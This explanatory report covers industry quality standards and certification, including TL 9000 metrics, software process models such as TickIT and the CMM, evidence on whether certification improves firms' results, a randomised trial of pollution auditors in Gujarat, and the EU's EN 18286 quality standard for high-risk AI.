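The delivery rules are stricter. Firms must measure against the date the customer requested as well as the date they promised, since otherwise a firm could look punctual by promising late dates. Early deliveries count as on time only if the customer authorised them (QuEST Forum's *TL 9000 Quality Management System Measurements Handbook OTD Examples* (2013)). A delivery delayed by a natural disaster still counts as late, according to QuEST Forum's *TL 9000 FAQ's for experienced users*. This is harsh on the supplier, but nobody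 has to decide which causes of delay to excuse.

Fix times are harder to compare. Release 4.0 of the Measurements Handbook gave firms 30 days to fix certain problems but let a contract change that period. A firm that promised a fix in 20 days and took 25 would be late, while a competitor that took 29 days under the standard period would be on time.

### Good figures and bad service

A firm can follow every rule and still report better performance than its customers would expect. For example, a switch that cut off all calls for 14 seconds every hour would be down for 34 hours a year, but its manufacturer would report no outages.

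Old equipment is a more realistic problem. Suppliers leave retired products, and any outages on them, out of their figures, along with software releases that no longer get new features. Telephone companies may keep using this equipment, and their customers lose service when it fails, but a supplier's figures improve as soon as it retires an unreliable model.

Suppliers also depend on customers for much of the data. Only customers can file problem reports, so a supplier whose customers have stopped filing them will have a good record. If no customer shares its outage data and the supplier has none of its own, the supplier may enter "Exempt", but it must show its auditor that it asked and that the customers refused. Certified customers must give their suppliers the data they need, but many telephone companies are not certified.

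If only some customers share data, the supplier reports on those. A supplier might be tempted to report only on its most satisfied customers. TIA QuEST Forum has issued an alert, listed on its home page, to clarify that suppliers must include every customer who provides usable data.

Firms may also report figures that are mistaken or false, since each calculates its own. In 2014 the Forum noticed anomalies in the data on optical fibre and wrote to the firms concerned. Many sent corrections, which made the industry's statistics more plausible. The Forum also agreed to try a process in which its experts would have to approve firms' new choices of product category. Such checks can catch a figure that differs greatly from the rest, but not one that a firm has made look slightly better than it is.

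The largest gap is that TL 9000 sets no performance targets. Carmakers specify numeric thresholds that a part must meet, but the Forum leaves targets to each supplier and its customers. A firm can therefore meet its reporting duty with very poor results, as long as it reports them accurately. The database shows these results without naming the firms. In a study of delivery, the worst performers in each category, all of them certified, delivered an average of 30% of their orders on time at first and 54% later (QuEST Forum's *Has TL 9000 Improved Telecommunications Industry Quality* (2011)).

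The shared definitions are probably more useful to buyers than the anonymous averages. An employee of one telephone company told the Forum that the company used TL 9000 measurements in a report card for its suppliers. A buyer that records its own outages with these measurements knows which supplier caused them and does not need to trust the supplier's figures.

### Did the measurements improve?

QuEST Forum has published a series of studies of its own data, and most of the reported results are improvements. *Quality Improvement Trends in Companies Using the TL 9000 Quality Management System* (2010) covered switching equipment in 2008 and 2009. Critical problem reports fell by more than 33% and major ones by just over 32%, while the share of problems fixed on time rose from 80% to 85%. In the delivery study, the range of results across product categories narrowed from 31–98% to 72–99%.

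A later study covered telephone companies' voice services from January 2011 to September 2012 (QuEST Forum, 2013). The average outage figure fell from 61 minutes to 45, and the worst company's fell from 218 to 145. The best company's stayed at about 18 minutes, which the Forum described as close to five nines. If these are yearly figures, that description is generous, because 18 minutes is more than three times what five nines allows.

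These studies cannot show that TL 9000 caused the improvements. The Forum considered it "logical to conclude" that access to the data had sped them up, but acknowledged that the figures covered only certified companies. Equipment may have improved everywhere as the technology matured. Firms also join and leave, and the worst result in a category can improve because one bad supplier drops out. QuEST Forum's *A Study Using the Repair Service Product Category* reports a 59% improvement in the worst result for problem reports between February 2011 and November 2012, but the same doubt applies to that figure.

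Comparing each firm's results before and after certification would be better, but the database is not well suited to it. Firms need to supply only three months of data before certification, and during those months they are already preparing for the audit.

TIA's article also credits TL 9000 with large gains at Nokia, including a tenfold reduction in software defects and $1.7 billion in benefits between 2012 and 2024. Nokia had a long-standing role in the Forum. During the same programme, Nokia also automated its testing and increased its certified quality staff from under 200 to more than 1,000. Either change could explain much of the result.

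### Certificates and the next edition

TL 9000 has stayed small. In 2014 the Forum gave awards to 51 companies for their first certificate. Its list of that year's certifications has about 75 entries, and 29 of them are sites of one company, JDSU. By comparison, aerospace certification bodies issued 1,792 first-time certificates in 2025.

Weak demand from buyers is a likely reason. The Forum reached a record 215 members in 2014 but had trouble attracting telephone companies. It surveyed them on why they were not certified and whether they required certificates from suppliers, then planned a seminar on the advantages of doing so. ANAB says only that some major telecoms organisations "recommend" certification. Even CommScope, an equipment maker that TIA presents as a success story, only prefers suppliers with TL 9000, though it requires them to have ISO 9001.

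The current Measurements Handbook dates from August 2020 (GlobalSpec's *TL 9000 Quality Management System Measurements Handbook*). The latest update to the requirements, as of June 2026, took effect on 1 October 2021. It added one requirement and reworded three, according to TIA QuEST Forum's *TL 9000 Requirements Handbook Release 6.3* (2021).

TIA restarted the working group on TL 9000 in June 2024. The group wants to make certification cheaper and quicker, possibly with several tiers, and to adapt measurements designed for physical equipment to networks that run largely as software. In spring 2025, TIA told firms that the next version was in development (TIA, 2025). Since then TIA has focused its publicity on DCE 9000, a new quality standard for data centres. All four of its press releases from October 2025 to April 2026 were about data centres (Telecom Ramblings' *Press Releases for tia*).

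TL 9000's requirements still reproduce ISO 9001:2015, and certificates to that edition lapse in 2029. TIA will therefore have to publish a new handbook early enough for firms to switch before then.

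## Software: an interpretation guide, trained auditors and a rival model

The software industry changed ISO 9001 less than the other four industries did. ISO published a guide to the existing clauses and Britain trained auditors to apply them, but neither added a requirement. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM), an American document from outside ISO, set out five levels for ranking software makers, and the largest buyer of software in the United States preferred it.

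### Why ISO 9001 fitted software badly

ISO 9001 suited factories, which design a part once and then make it many times. In software, nearly all the work is design. Copying a finished program costs almost nothing and rarely introduces faults. The grinder in the car example made about 32 oversized shafts in every million, but if a program has a fault, every copy has it, so a capability index has nothing to measure and a buyer learns nothing by inspecting a sample of the copies.

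Testing is also less informative for software. If a shaft fits at 19.95 mm and at 20.05 mm, an engineer can assume that it fits at 20.00 mm. A calendar program can work for 1999 and 2001 and still fail on 29 February 2000. Trying every case is rarely possible. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970, testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A mathematical proof can show that it has none if the specification is precise enough, but few firms in the 1990s used such proofs.

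Some of ISO 9001's clauses therefore applied oddly to software. One, suited to jobs like welding, required continuous monitoring of any process whose results a firm could not fully verify afterwards. Read literally, it covered almost all programming. Another required firms to calibrate their test equipment. *Striking It Right The First Time*, an advice article for software firms in the magazine Dataquest, warns against auditors who would tell a firm to "calibrate your floppy disks".

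### A guide with no requirements

In 1991 ISO published ISO 9000-3, a guide to applying ISO 9001 to software. It was worded as recommendations, using "should". Paulk (1995) noted in *How ISO 9001 Compares with the CMM* that the guide's main sections ran to about eleven pages, compared with five for the requirements in ISO 9001. The guide expanded the clause on design into six sections, covering the customer's specification, development planning, quality planning, programming, testing and configuration management.

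The guide gave auditors the least help on the points where they disagreed most. It repeated ISO 9001's clause on corrective action word for word, without explanation. On measurement, it said that "there are currently no universally accepted measures of software quality", which was honest but left auditors to decide what data to expect.

The first edition followed the stages of a software project, and later ones follow the clause order of ISO 9001. According to ISO (2018), the current edition, the 69-page ISO/IEC/IEEE 90003, does not add to or change the requirements of ISO 9001:2015. ISO does not intend it as criteria for certification, though a firm may choose to have its system assessed against both documents.

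The guide has always lagged behind the standard. New editions came out three years after the 1994 version of ISO 9001, four years after the 2000 version, six years after the 2008 version and three years after the 2015 version. ISO confirmed the current guide in 2025, then replaced the edition of ISO 9001 that the guide explains a year later. BSI's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 90003:2018* (2018), lists the guide as under review. The delay does little harm because software firms hold ordinary ISO 9001 certificates.

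### TickIT: changing the auditor

Britain's Department of Trade and Industry created the TickIT scheme in the early 1990s. The scheme left ISO 9001 unchanged and focused on the people who applied it. According to Hill (1994), in *How To Get ISO9000/TickIT Certification Right First Time*, certification bodies had to use auditors with TickIT training, and a software firm that wanted a UK-accredited certificate had to go through the scheme.

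The training mattered because the clauses were short. ISO 9001 required design reviews, for example, but did not explain what counted as one. Paulk reports that the TickIT course gave three examples, ranging from a colleague's desk check to a Fagan inspection, a formal procedure in which trained reviewers check the work line by line. The course taught auditors to consider the type and criticality of the project. A TickIT auditor could therefore accept a desk check for a stock-keeping program but reject it for railway signalling software.

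Hill, who worked for the certification body DNV, wrote that a substantial number of IT organisations did not get their certificate at the first audit. Dataquest lists common causes, such as missing or outdated project plans, uncontrolled design changes and poorly reviewed contracts. All of these breached ISO 9001 itself, and TickIT contributed auditors who could recognise such breaches in software projects. The weakness was that auditors and firms had no text to settle disagreements about whether a review was good enough.

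According to the website of TickITplus, the successor scheme, a survey found that TickIT's users wanted credit for improvement, similar to the five levels of the CMM's successor, and coverage of other standards, such as those for IT service management. The website also describes TickIT's plain pass or fail as a serious limitation, because customers had begun to need clearer evidence of suppliers' performance. TickITplus started in 2011 with five grades: Foundation, Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum. A Bronze firm has written processes that differ from project to project, while a Platinum firm uses measurements to improve its processes.

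The original TickIT scheme closed in November 2014. GASQ's *TickITplus certification scheme now live* lists only three certification bodies accredited at the start, and the history published by TickITplus gives no totals for certificates. TickITplus still has some users, including the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* for the laboratory covers software work at Foundation level, including work in its data science and AI department.

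### The Capability Maturity Model

The CMM came from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The SEI began work in 1986 on a way to judge the Pentagon's software contractors. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) set out the version that most firms used in the 1990s.

| Level | Name | How the organisation works | Process areas added |
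|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Ad hoc, depending on individual effort | None |
| 2 | Repeatable | Plans projects and tracks their cost, schedule and functions | 6, including configuration management |
| 3 | Defined | Adapts one documented process to each project | 7, including training and peer reviews |
| 4 | Managed | Measures its process and products in detail | 2 |
| 5 | Optimising | Uses the measurements to prevent defects and improve | 3 |

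The levels are cumulative. A firm at level 3 must satisfy all thirteen process areas at levels 2 and 3, and a single gap at level 2 leaves it at level 1 even if it satisfies every other area. The model is more than 500 pages long because each area contains detailed practices. For example, ISO 9001 required some kind of design review, while the CMM called for peer reviews at level 3 and listed the pieces of work that needed them.

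Paulk compared the two documents in a 1994 report for the institute, which he published as an article the following January. He went through ISO 9001's twenty clauses and looked for the matching CMM practices, often sentence by sentence. He called the exercise subjective. He also managed the development of the CMM's next version and admitted that his preference for it might be biased.

A firm that did only what ISO 9001 and its guide called for would meet most of the CMM's level 2 goals and many at level 3, but it could still be at level 1. Paulk gathered from private discussions that many level 1 organisations had ISO 9001 certificates. He expected a firm at level 2 or above to get a certificate fairly easily if it also attended to delivery, installation and bought-in software, which the CMM covered badly.

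He attributed the mismatch partly to how much ISO 9001 left to the auditor. For the clause on preventive action, some auditors expected a defect-prevention programme like those in factories, which is a practice at level 5, the top of the CMM. Others only expected the firm to deal with problems that users reported, which is level 2, one step above the bottom. Auditors also differed on statistics. Most would probably accept data from individual projects, but a few demanded a company-wide database and control charts.

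Paulk also cites cases in which a CMM assessment found significant problems that an earlier ISO 9001 audit had missed. He attributes this to the greater depth of the CMM investigation.

### What buyers required

Pentagon agencies sent teams to evaluate bidders against the CMM, and by 1998 several agencies were often evaluating the same contractor. *Reuse of Software Capability Evaluations in Source Selection* (1998), a Pentagon plan, proposed a shared repository of results to cut the duplication. It let a new team reuse an earlier team's observations but generally not its ratings, because two teams could rate the same observations differently even with 500 pages of detail to guide them.

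In October 1999 the Pentagon made level 3, or an equivalent, its goal for contractors on its largest programmes. A bidder that fell short had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The evaluation had to cover the business unit that would do the work, according to *Using CMMI with Defense Acquisition* (Jarzombek 2002), slides by the Pentagon official in charge of software-intensive systems. Interim rules replaced the policy in October 2002, and Jarzombek thought Pentagon policy was unlikely to name any model again.

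Contractors had already invested heavily. One Air Force software group spent three years and the equivalent of $1.5 million in labour training staff in process improvement, according to Route Fifty's *AF coders earn 3rd star* (1997). Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002) reports that the institute's survey of software organisations grew from 156 in 1993 to 1,638 in 2002, and that the number claiming level 5 rose from one to 86.

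Buyers had to be careful with those claims. The institute would confirm that an authorised assessor had led an assessment, but not that the result was right. Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official, said that virtually every large defence contractor had at least one unit at level 4 or above, but that less mature units still wrote most defence software. He also said that some buyers could "barely spell the word 'software'". GAO's *Information Technology* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, applied a version of the model for software buyers to the Defense Logistics Agency and found that the agency could not acquire software effectively.

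The CMM's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), is still widely used. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) counts 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025, including 5,120 in 2025. China accounts for 79% of the appraised units, the United States for 9.5% and India for 6.8%, so the model has spread far beyond the Pentagon's contractors. Nearly three-quarters of the appraisals covered units of 50 people or fewer.

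In 2025, 99% of appraisals were for just two of the five levels, with 75% for level 3 and 24% for level 5. Organisations choose which level to aim for, and few seem to see a market for the others. Mosemann's complaint also still applies. The CMMI Institute still advises buyers to check that the appraisal covers the division doing the work, not an unrelated part of the supplier. It also tells them to stop citing the old CMM in contracts, a task that users of a guide don't have.

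In June 2026 ISACA, the institute's parent and a professional association for IT auditors, launched a version of CMMI for AI. It adds AI-specific context to nearly half of CMMI's practices. ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New CMMI AI Maturity Model to Strengthen AI Governance* names IBM Consulting as both the sponsor of the working group and one of the three firms evaluated in the pilot.

### Is guidance enough?

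The best argument for guidance is that software practice was still changing. The Pentagon's 1998 plan called software engineering "a relatively immature discipline". Many firms then worked in sequence, from a full specification to design, programming and testing. Today many build software in short cycles and revise the requirements as they go. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, the Pentagon's current advice to its buyers, describes contracts that allow this as critical to success. A mandatory complete specification in 1991 would have put many good firms in breach of the ISO standard. A numerical limit on defects would have been no better, because the industry had no agreed way to count them.

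ISO 9000-3 by itself seems to have changed little. Firms could obtain ISO 9001 certificates even if the CMM classed their processes as ad hoc, and the guide gave auditors no grounds to refuse them. Buyers who wanted to distinguish good suppliers from bad turned to the CMM, and TickIT's users asked for something similar.

But the CMM was also voluntary, and no firm had to meet it until a buyer asked for a particular level. It gained force when the Pentagon wrote it into its purchasing rules, just as TickIT did when British accreditation made it compulsory. Whether a standard is voluntary on paper matters less than whether someone with power over the firm uses it, and the same could be true of NIST's AI guidance, which is voluntary too. The CMM's detail also helped, because it gave buyers something specific to demand.

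Guidance suited the unsettled parts of software work, such as measuring quality, but some practices were already well established by the early 1990s. Few engineers would have disputed that a firm should know which version of its code it had shipped, or that someone other than the author should review critical code. ISO could have put these practices in a short supplement of testable requirements and left the rest to the guide. An auditor could then have recorded, for example, that nobody had reviewed a module before its release. The carmakers are now moving in this direction with the software requirements planned for the next IATF 16949. The hard part is judging which practices are settled, because a firm can lose its certificate over a mistaken requirement but not over mistaken advice in a guide.

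## Whether certification changes results

Firms with ISO 9001 certificates tend to be more profitable and grow faster than firms without them. It is hard to tell how much of this the certificate causes, because firms choose whether to apply and well-run firms are more likely to do so (selection bias).

Suppose an industry has 100 well-run firms with a profit margin of 10% and 100 badly run firms with a margin of 4%. Well-run firms find the audit easy, so 80 of them get a certificate, compared with 20 of the badly run firms. Certified firms then have an average margin of 8.8% and uncertified firms 5.2%. A researcher who compared the two groups would credit the certificate with adding 3.6 percentage points to profit margins even if it had no effect.

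A lottery would solve the problem, because it would put about as many well-run firms in one group as in the other. Nobody seems to have run one for ISO 9001. The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms’ Performance* reviews 28 quantitative studies, none of them a randomised trial.

Researchers use two substitutes, often together. One is to compare how much each firm's results changed after certification, which removes lasting differences between firms. In the example no margin changes, so this method would correctly find no effect, but it would give the wrong answer if the well-run firms' margins were already rising. The other is to match each certified firm with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand, which fails when good and bad management look the same in the data.

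### Certified firms in California

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), one of the most careful studies of ISO 9001, combined both methods. It followed nearly 1,000 single-plant manufacturers in California. Levine and Toffel used 143,580 yearly records to estimate how likely a firm was to adopt the standard in a given year, based on its size, sales, pay, injuries, industry and region. They then paired each of 471 adopters with a firm that had a similar estimated probability but had not adopted.

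Afterwards, the adopters' employment grew by about 10 percentage points more than that of the matched firms, according to the World Bank. Relative to the matched firms, their total payroll rose by 17.7% and their average annual pay by 7.5%. Their sales also grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The two groups were well matched on most measures. Before adoption, sales had been growing by about 21% in one group and 20% in the other. The match was weaker on injuries. Among the pairs with enough data, injury rates had been rising by about 16% at the adopters and had fallen by about 4% at the matched firms. Injury rates often return to normal after a bad year, so part of the adopters' later improvement may have happened even without the standard.

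Levine and Toffel also compared how many firms survived, using a larger sample of 1,244. The adopters' odds of survival were 17 times those of the matched firms, but the survival rates differed by about 4.5 percentage points, because few firms closed. The comparison within pairs depended on only 47 pairs, since both firms survived in all the others.

The certificate may not explain the difference, because an owner who plans to retire and close the firm in two years has little reason to pay for an audit. Levine and Toffel used credit ratings and scores for how promptly firms paid their bills to check whether the matched firms were already in financial trouble. They found the two groups about equal, but such data would not reveal an owner's plans.

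A certificate can also help a firm without improving its products. If a large customer buys only from certified suppliers, the certificate brings in orders, which pay for more staff and higher wages. The study did not measure defects or returned goods, so it cannot show whether customers got better products.

### Profits, and the advantage of going early

Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005) tracked the finances of American listed companies from 1987 to 1997. They found that after ISO 9001 certification, profits relative to sales and to assets improved by more than they would otherwise have expected. The gains usually appeared within two years and lasted up to five. The paper also describes an objection that matters for sector standards, that ISO 9001's text is too generic to improve performance and the certificate merely signals good management.

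Good management alone doesn't easily explain an improvement that starts around the time of certification, since a well-run firm would already have been doing well. But certification is often part of a wider effort. A company might hire a new production director, replace old machines and get certified in the same year. If its results then improve, its accounts won't show which change was responsible.

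In a 2008 study of car suppliers, Mary Benner and Francisco Veloso examined whether it mattered when a firm adopted the standard. Early adopters gained in both measures of profit, while later adopters gained less. One explanation is that a certificate stops being an advantage once competitors have it too. The only certified bidder may win a contract because of its certificate, but when all ten bidders are certified, the buyer has to choose on something else.

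The late adopters may also have differed from the early ones, who presumably wanted the standard, in that many needed it to keep a customer. Because QS-9000 included all of ISO 9001, a study of ISO 9001 among car suppliers probably mixes the effects of the generic text, the carmakers' additions and the carmakers' pressure.

Reviews of the wider literature reach different conclusions about profits. The World Bank counted 16 studies of profitability, which covered environmental and Fairtrade certificates as well as ISO 9001. Thirteen found a positive effect, two a negative one and one no significant effect. *Benefits of the ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 standards* (Tarí, Molina-Azorín and Heras, 2012) reviewed 82 studies of ISO 9001 and found the financial effects inconclusive. Some studies found that certified firms outperformed others, and some found no significant difference.

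The 2012 review did find clear benefits for operations, staff and customers, such as better documentation, fewer mistakes and fewer complaints. One would expect these effects from a standard about running processes. But researchers often measure them by asking managers, whereas they take profit figures from accounts. The quality directors in the Spanish aerospace survey were likewise rating their own work.

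The World Bank also warns that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which would make standards look more effective than they are. The Bank gave priority to recent and frequently cited studies, which could strengthen this bias.

### Firms that only hold the certificate

Most of these studies record only whether a firm is certified. In *Internalization of Quality Management Standards* (2020), Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues found more than 800 articles that did this and only 26 that examined how thoroughly firms used the standard. Two certified firms may use it very differently. If half the certified firms in an industry follow their procedures and cut defects by 20%, while the other half ignore theirs and see no change, a study that records only certification will find an average cut of 10%, which describes neither group.

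Eitan Naveh and Alfred Marcus surveyed 924 companies in the United States and Canada. They distinguished installing the standard from using it, according to *A Review of the Literature to Understand Diversity in ISO 9001 Adoption* (Dick, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Tarí, 2013). Naveh and Marcus asked, among other things, whether the standard had become part of the regular routine, whether staff used its documents in daily practice, and whether the firm prepared for external audits at the last minute.

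Firms had to install the standard properly, but they gained a distinct operating advantage when they used it daily and as a reason to change how they worked. Better operating performance did not automatically lead to better business performance. A factory can waste less material and still lose money if its customers want a different product.

All the firms in the survey had adopted the standard, so the comparison avoids bias from which firms apply for a certificate. But the firms chose whether to use the standard daily, which introduces another selection bias. A firm with capable managers and low staff turnover is more likely to keep its procedures up to date, and would probably have had fewer defects anyway. Firms also reported their own habits, and a quality manager has good reason to say that staff use the documents.

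Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor studied 170 companies in China and found that firms chose between real and symbolic compliance based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. This fits the car industry, where buyers check the parts as well as the certificate. It also suggests that a standard that produces good results in an industry with attentive buyers could achieve very little in one without them.

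Olivier Boiral interviewed 60 people in Canada and compared certification to getting a degree, with firms cramming for a predictable exam and some cheating. Interviews like these are a good way to learn how people evade a system, but 60 of them cannot show how common evasion is. Dick and colleagues also describe a study of 872 Canadian firms in which those that sought certification for internal reasons did better than those responding mainly to outside pressure.

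That finding is awkward for sector standards, because suppliers usually adopt them under pressure from customers. But the study from China suggests that this pressure works better when customers keep checking than when they only ask for a certificate.

### Spanish tourism and the missing comparison

Spain's tourist industry is a rare case where a generic standard and industry standards can be compared side by side. According to *The future of standardised quality management in tourism* (Casadesús, Marimon Viadiu and Alonso-Almeida, 2010), Spain developed up to seventeen national standards for different parts of the trade, including hotels, restaurants, rural accommodation, spas and travel agencies. Hotels could be certified to the Spanish "Q" standard or to the generic ISO 9001.

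Alonso Almeida, Marimon and Bernardo (2013) compared how the two certificates had spread by fitting S-shaped growth curves to the official numbers and studying several hotels and restaurants. They found that the two standards were at different stages and concluded that Q was growing at the expense of ISO 9001.

A supplier that meets IATF 16949 or AS9100 also meets ISO 9001, so neither standard can draw firms away from it. In Spanish tourism, the industry standard competed with the generic one, and hotels evidently valued the national certificate enough to choose it. An industry that writes its own standard can therefore draw firms away from the international one, which may hurt a hotel group that wants a certificate its foreign partners recognise.

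The number of certificates does not measure whether guests were more comfortable or hotels better run. Q may have spread because it suited hotels better, because it cost less, or because Spanish guests recognised it. A curve fitted to past numbers would look the same in each case. Forecasts from such curves are also unreliable. In the car industry, for example, the number of certificates passed the predicted ceiling.

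A fair test of what a sector standard adds would compare firms that hold only ISO 9001 with similar firms in the same industry that also meet the sector's requirements, and track defects in both groups from before certification. None of the studies here does this, and neither do Johnson's surveys of car suppliers, the Spanish aerospace survey or QuEST Forum's figures.

Firms certified to a sector standard are hard to compare with similar firms that have only ISO 9001, partly because a successful sector standard leaves few such firms. Once every direct supplier to Ford needs IATF 16949, the firms with only ISO 9001 probably make simpler parts or sell to less demanding customers, which would also affect their defect rates.

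Carmakers could still use their own records to study whether moving from QS-9000 to ISO/TS 16949 reduced faults. Suppliers moved at different times before the 2006 deadline, and carmakers counted faulty parts from each. They could compare the change in a supplier's faults after its move with the change over the same period among suppliers that had not yet moved. Eager suppliers probably moved first, which could bias the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than a count of certificates.

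Research on coffee shows that the content of an industry's standard can matter. In a Ugandan study described by the World Bank, growers certified to UTZ, Rainforest Alliance and 4C had higher yields and earned significantly more from coffee. Growers certified as both Fairtrade and organic earned less, because their yields fell and the higher price did not make up for it. These schemes are not versions of ISO 9001, however, and a lower yield may be an acceptable result of using fewer chemicals.

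### Who pays the auditor

The evidence on auditors is better than the evidence on standards, because researchers have run a randomised trial. It covered pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the market worked much like the one for ISO certificates. Factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

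Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and assigned the rest at random to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
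- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it.

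Auditors' false readings tended to fall just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where a result would pass without looking suspiciously good.

| Dust readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The change therefore came from the same firms reporting more honestly when their pay no longer depended on the factory, rather than from better auditors.

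The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. When a reading was slightly over the limit, the regulator rarely threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off, but it took one of these steps more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

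Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonus pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers caution that the results might weaken over time if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

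The trial is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. The effect may be smaller for ISO 9001, where large certification bodies have reputations to protect and accreditation bodies oversee them. But Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, and neither that risk nor the limit on repeat work stopped them from misreporting.

Research on factory inspections for Western brands has found similar results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' compliance with codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when a team member had audited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training and all-male teams also reported fewer violations.

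This study covers far more audits than the Gujarat trial, and its setting is closer to a carmaker checking its suppliers. But nobody assigned the auditors at random or repeated their work. A brand may pay for an audit itself because it already distrusts the factory, which would raise the number of violations in those audits. A returning auditor may report fewer violations because the factory has fixed the earlier ones. The finding on payment is more convincing than the one on returning auditors because the Gujarat trial, which had a better design, produced the same result.

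Both studies support paying auditors from a common fund, which an industry could do by collecting fees from certified firms and assigning the auditors itself. The carmakers and aerospace companies observe some audits but still let the supplier choose and pay the certification body. Observation is also a weaker check than the one in Gujarat, because auditors know when they are being observed and can be more careful. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to PIP, so the factory could prepare for them.

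Repeat checks are harder for a quality system than for a chimney. If two engineers measure the same chimney a few days apart and get very different readings, this suggests that one of them is careless or dishonest. But two auditors may honestly disagree about whether managers promote a "quality culture", and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to guess each other's opinion. Repeat checks would work for requirements that leave a definite trace, such as a signed inspection record for each part shipped. A second auditor could ask for the records of twenty parts and compare the result with the first auditor's report.

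## The European quality standard for high-risk AI

Like the makers of medical devices before it, the European Union (EU) chose a separate text over ISO's when it needed a quality standard for AI. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, lists high-risk examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people who want a loan. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to run a quality management system.

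ISO/IEC 42001 came out six months before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Commission decided that firms could not use it to satisfy Article 17. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, wrote a new standard at the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes this standard, EN 18286:2026, as the first to support the Act. It applies to AI providers in any sector.

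### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The European Commission explained its decision in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It had found "foundational differences in the understanding of the concept of 'risk'" and in the purposes of the two management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty, while the Act, like ISO 13485, defines risk only in terms of harm. The Act's idea of harm is wider than the one for medical devices because it includes violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

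Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. The software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down gaps in employment, so it rejects many women who took time off to have children. The employers who bought it are satisfied because it quickly produces shortlists that are good enough. The rejected women aren't customers and probably don't know that software ranked them. If the firm looks only at its own objectives, it will record a small chance of a lawsuit and rank it below the risk of losing a large customer. Under the Act, the discrimination itself is the risk, and the firm has to reduce it even if no customer complains.

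This comparison is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, because its impact assessment might well lead a conscientious firm to find the problem. But under the standard, the firm itself decides how much discrimination is too much.

The two standards also differ in scope. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation governs AI in general, whereas EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems and whether each one complies with the Act, according to slides from a webinar by the certification body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026, *EN 18286*). As Dhiman points out, the Act's duties apply when a company puts a system on the market or uses it, however mature the company's management is. A developer with nine sound products and one discriminatory one could reasonably keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the discriminatory product would still be illegal.

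CEN and CENELEC could have kept the text of ISO/IEC 42001 and added to it, as the carmakers did with ISO 9001. That would have supplied the missing requirements, but the additions would also have had to override the ISO text's meaning of risk. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post on the draft by adamleonsmith, reports that the Commission's AI Office had already said by May 2024 that the ISO text did not completely match the Act. There was therefore a good case for a separate standard, but choosing one means that the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates many AI firms already hold have no legal effect under Article 17.

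### What EN 18286 borrows

CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), includes annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001:2015 and ISO/IEC 42001. The draft takes the usual parts of a management system from these standards, such as a quality policy, measurable objectives, competent staff, controlled documents and regular reviews. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with ISO/IEC 42001 as high in all these areas. A firm already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its system.

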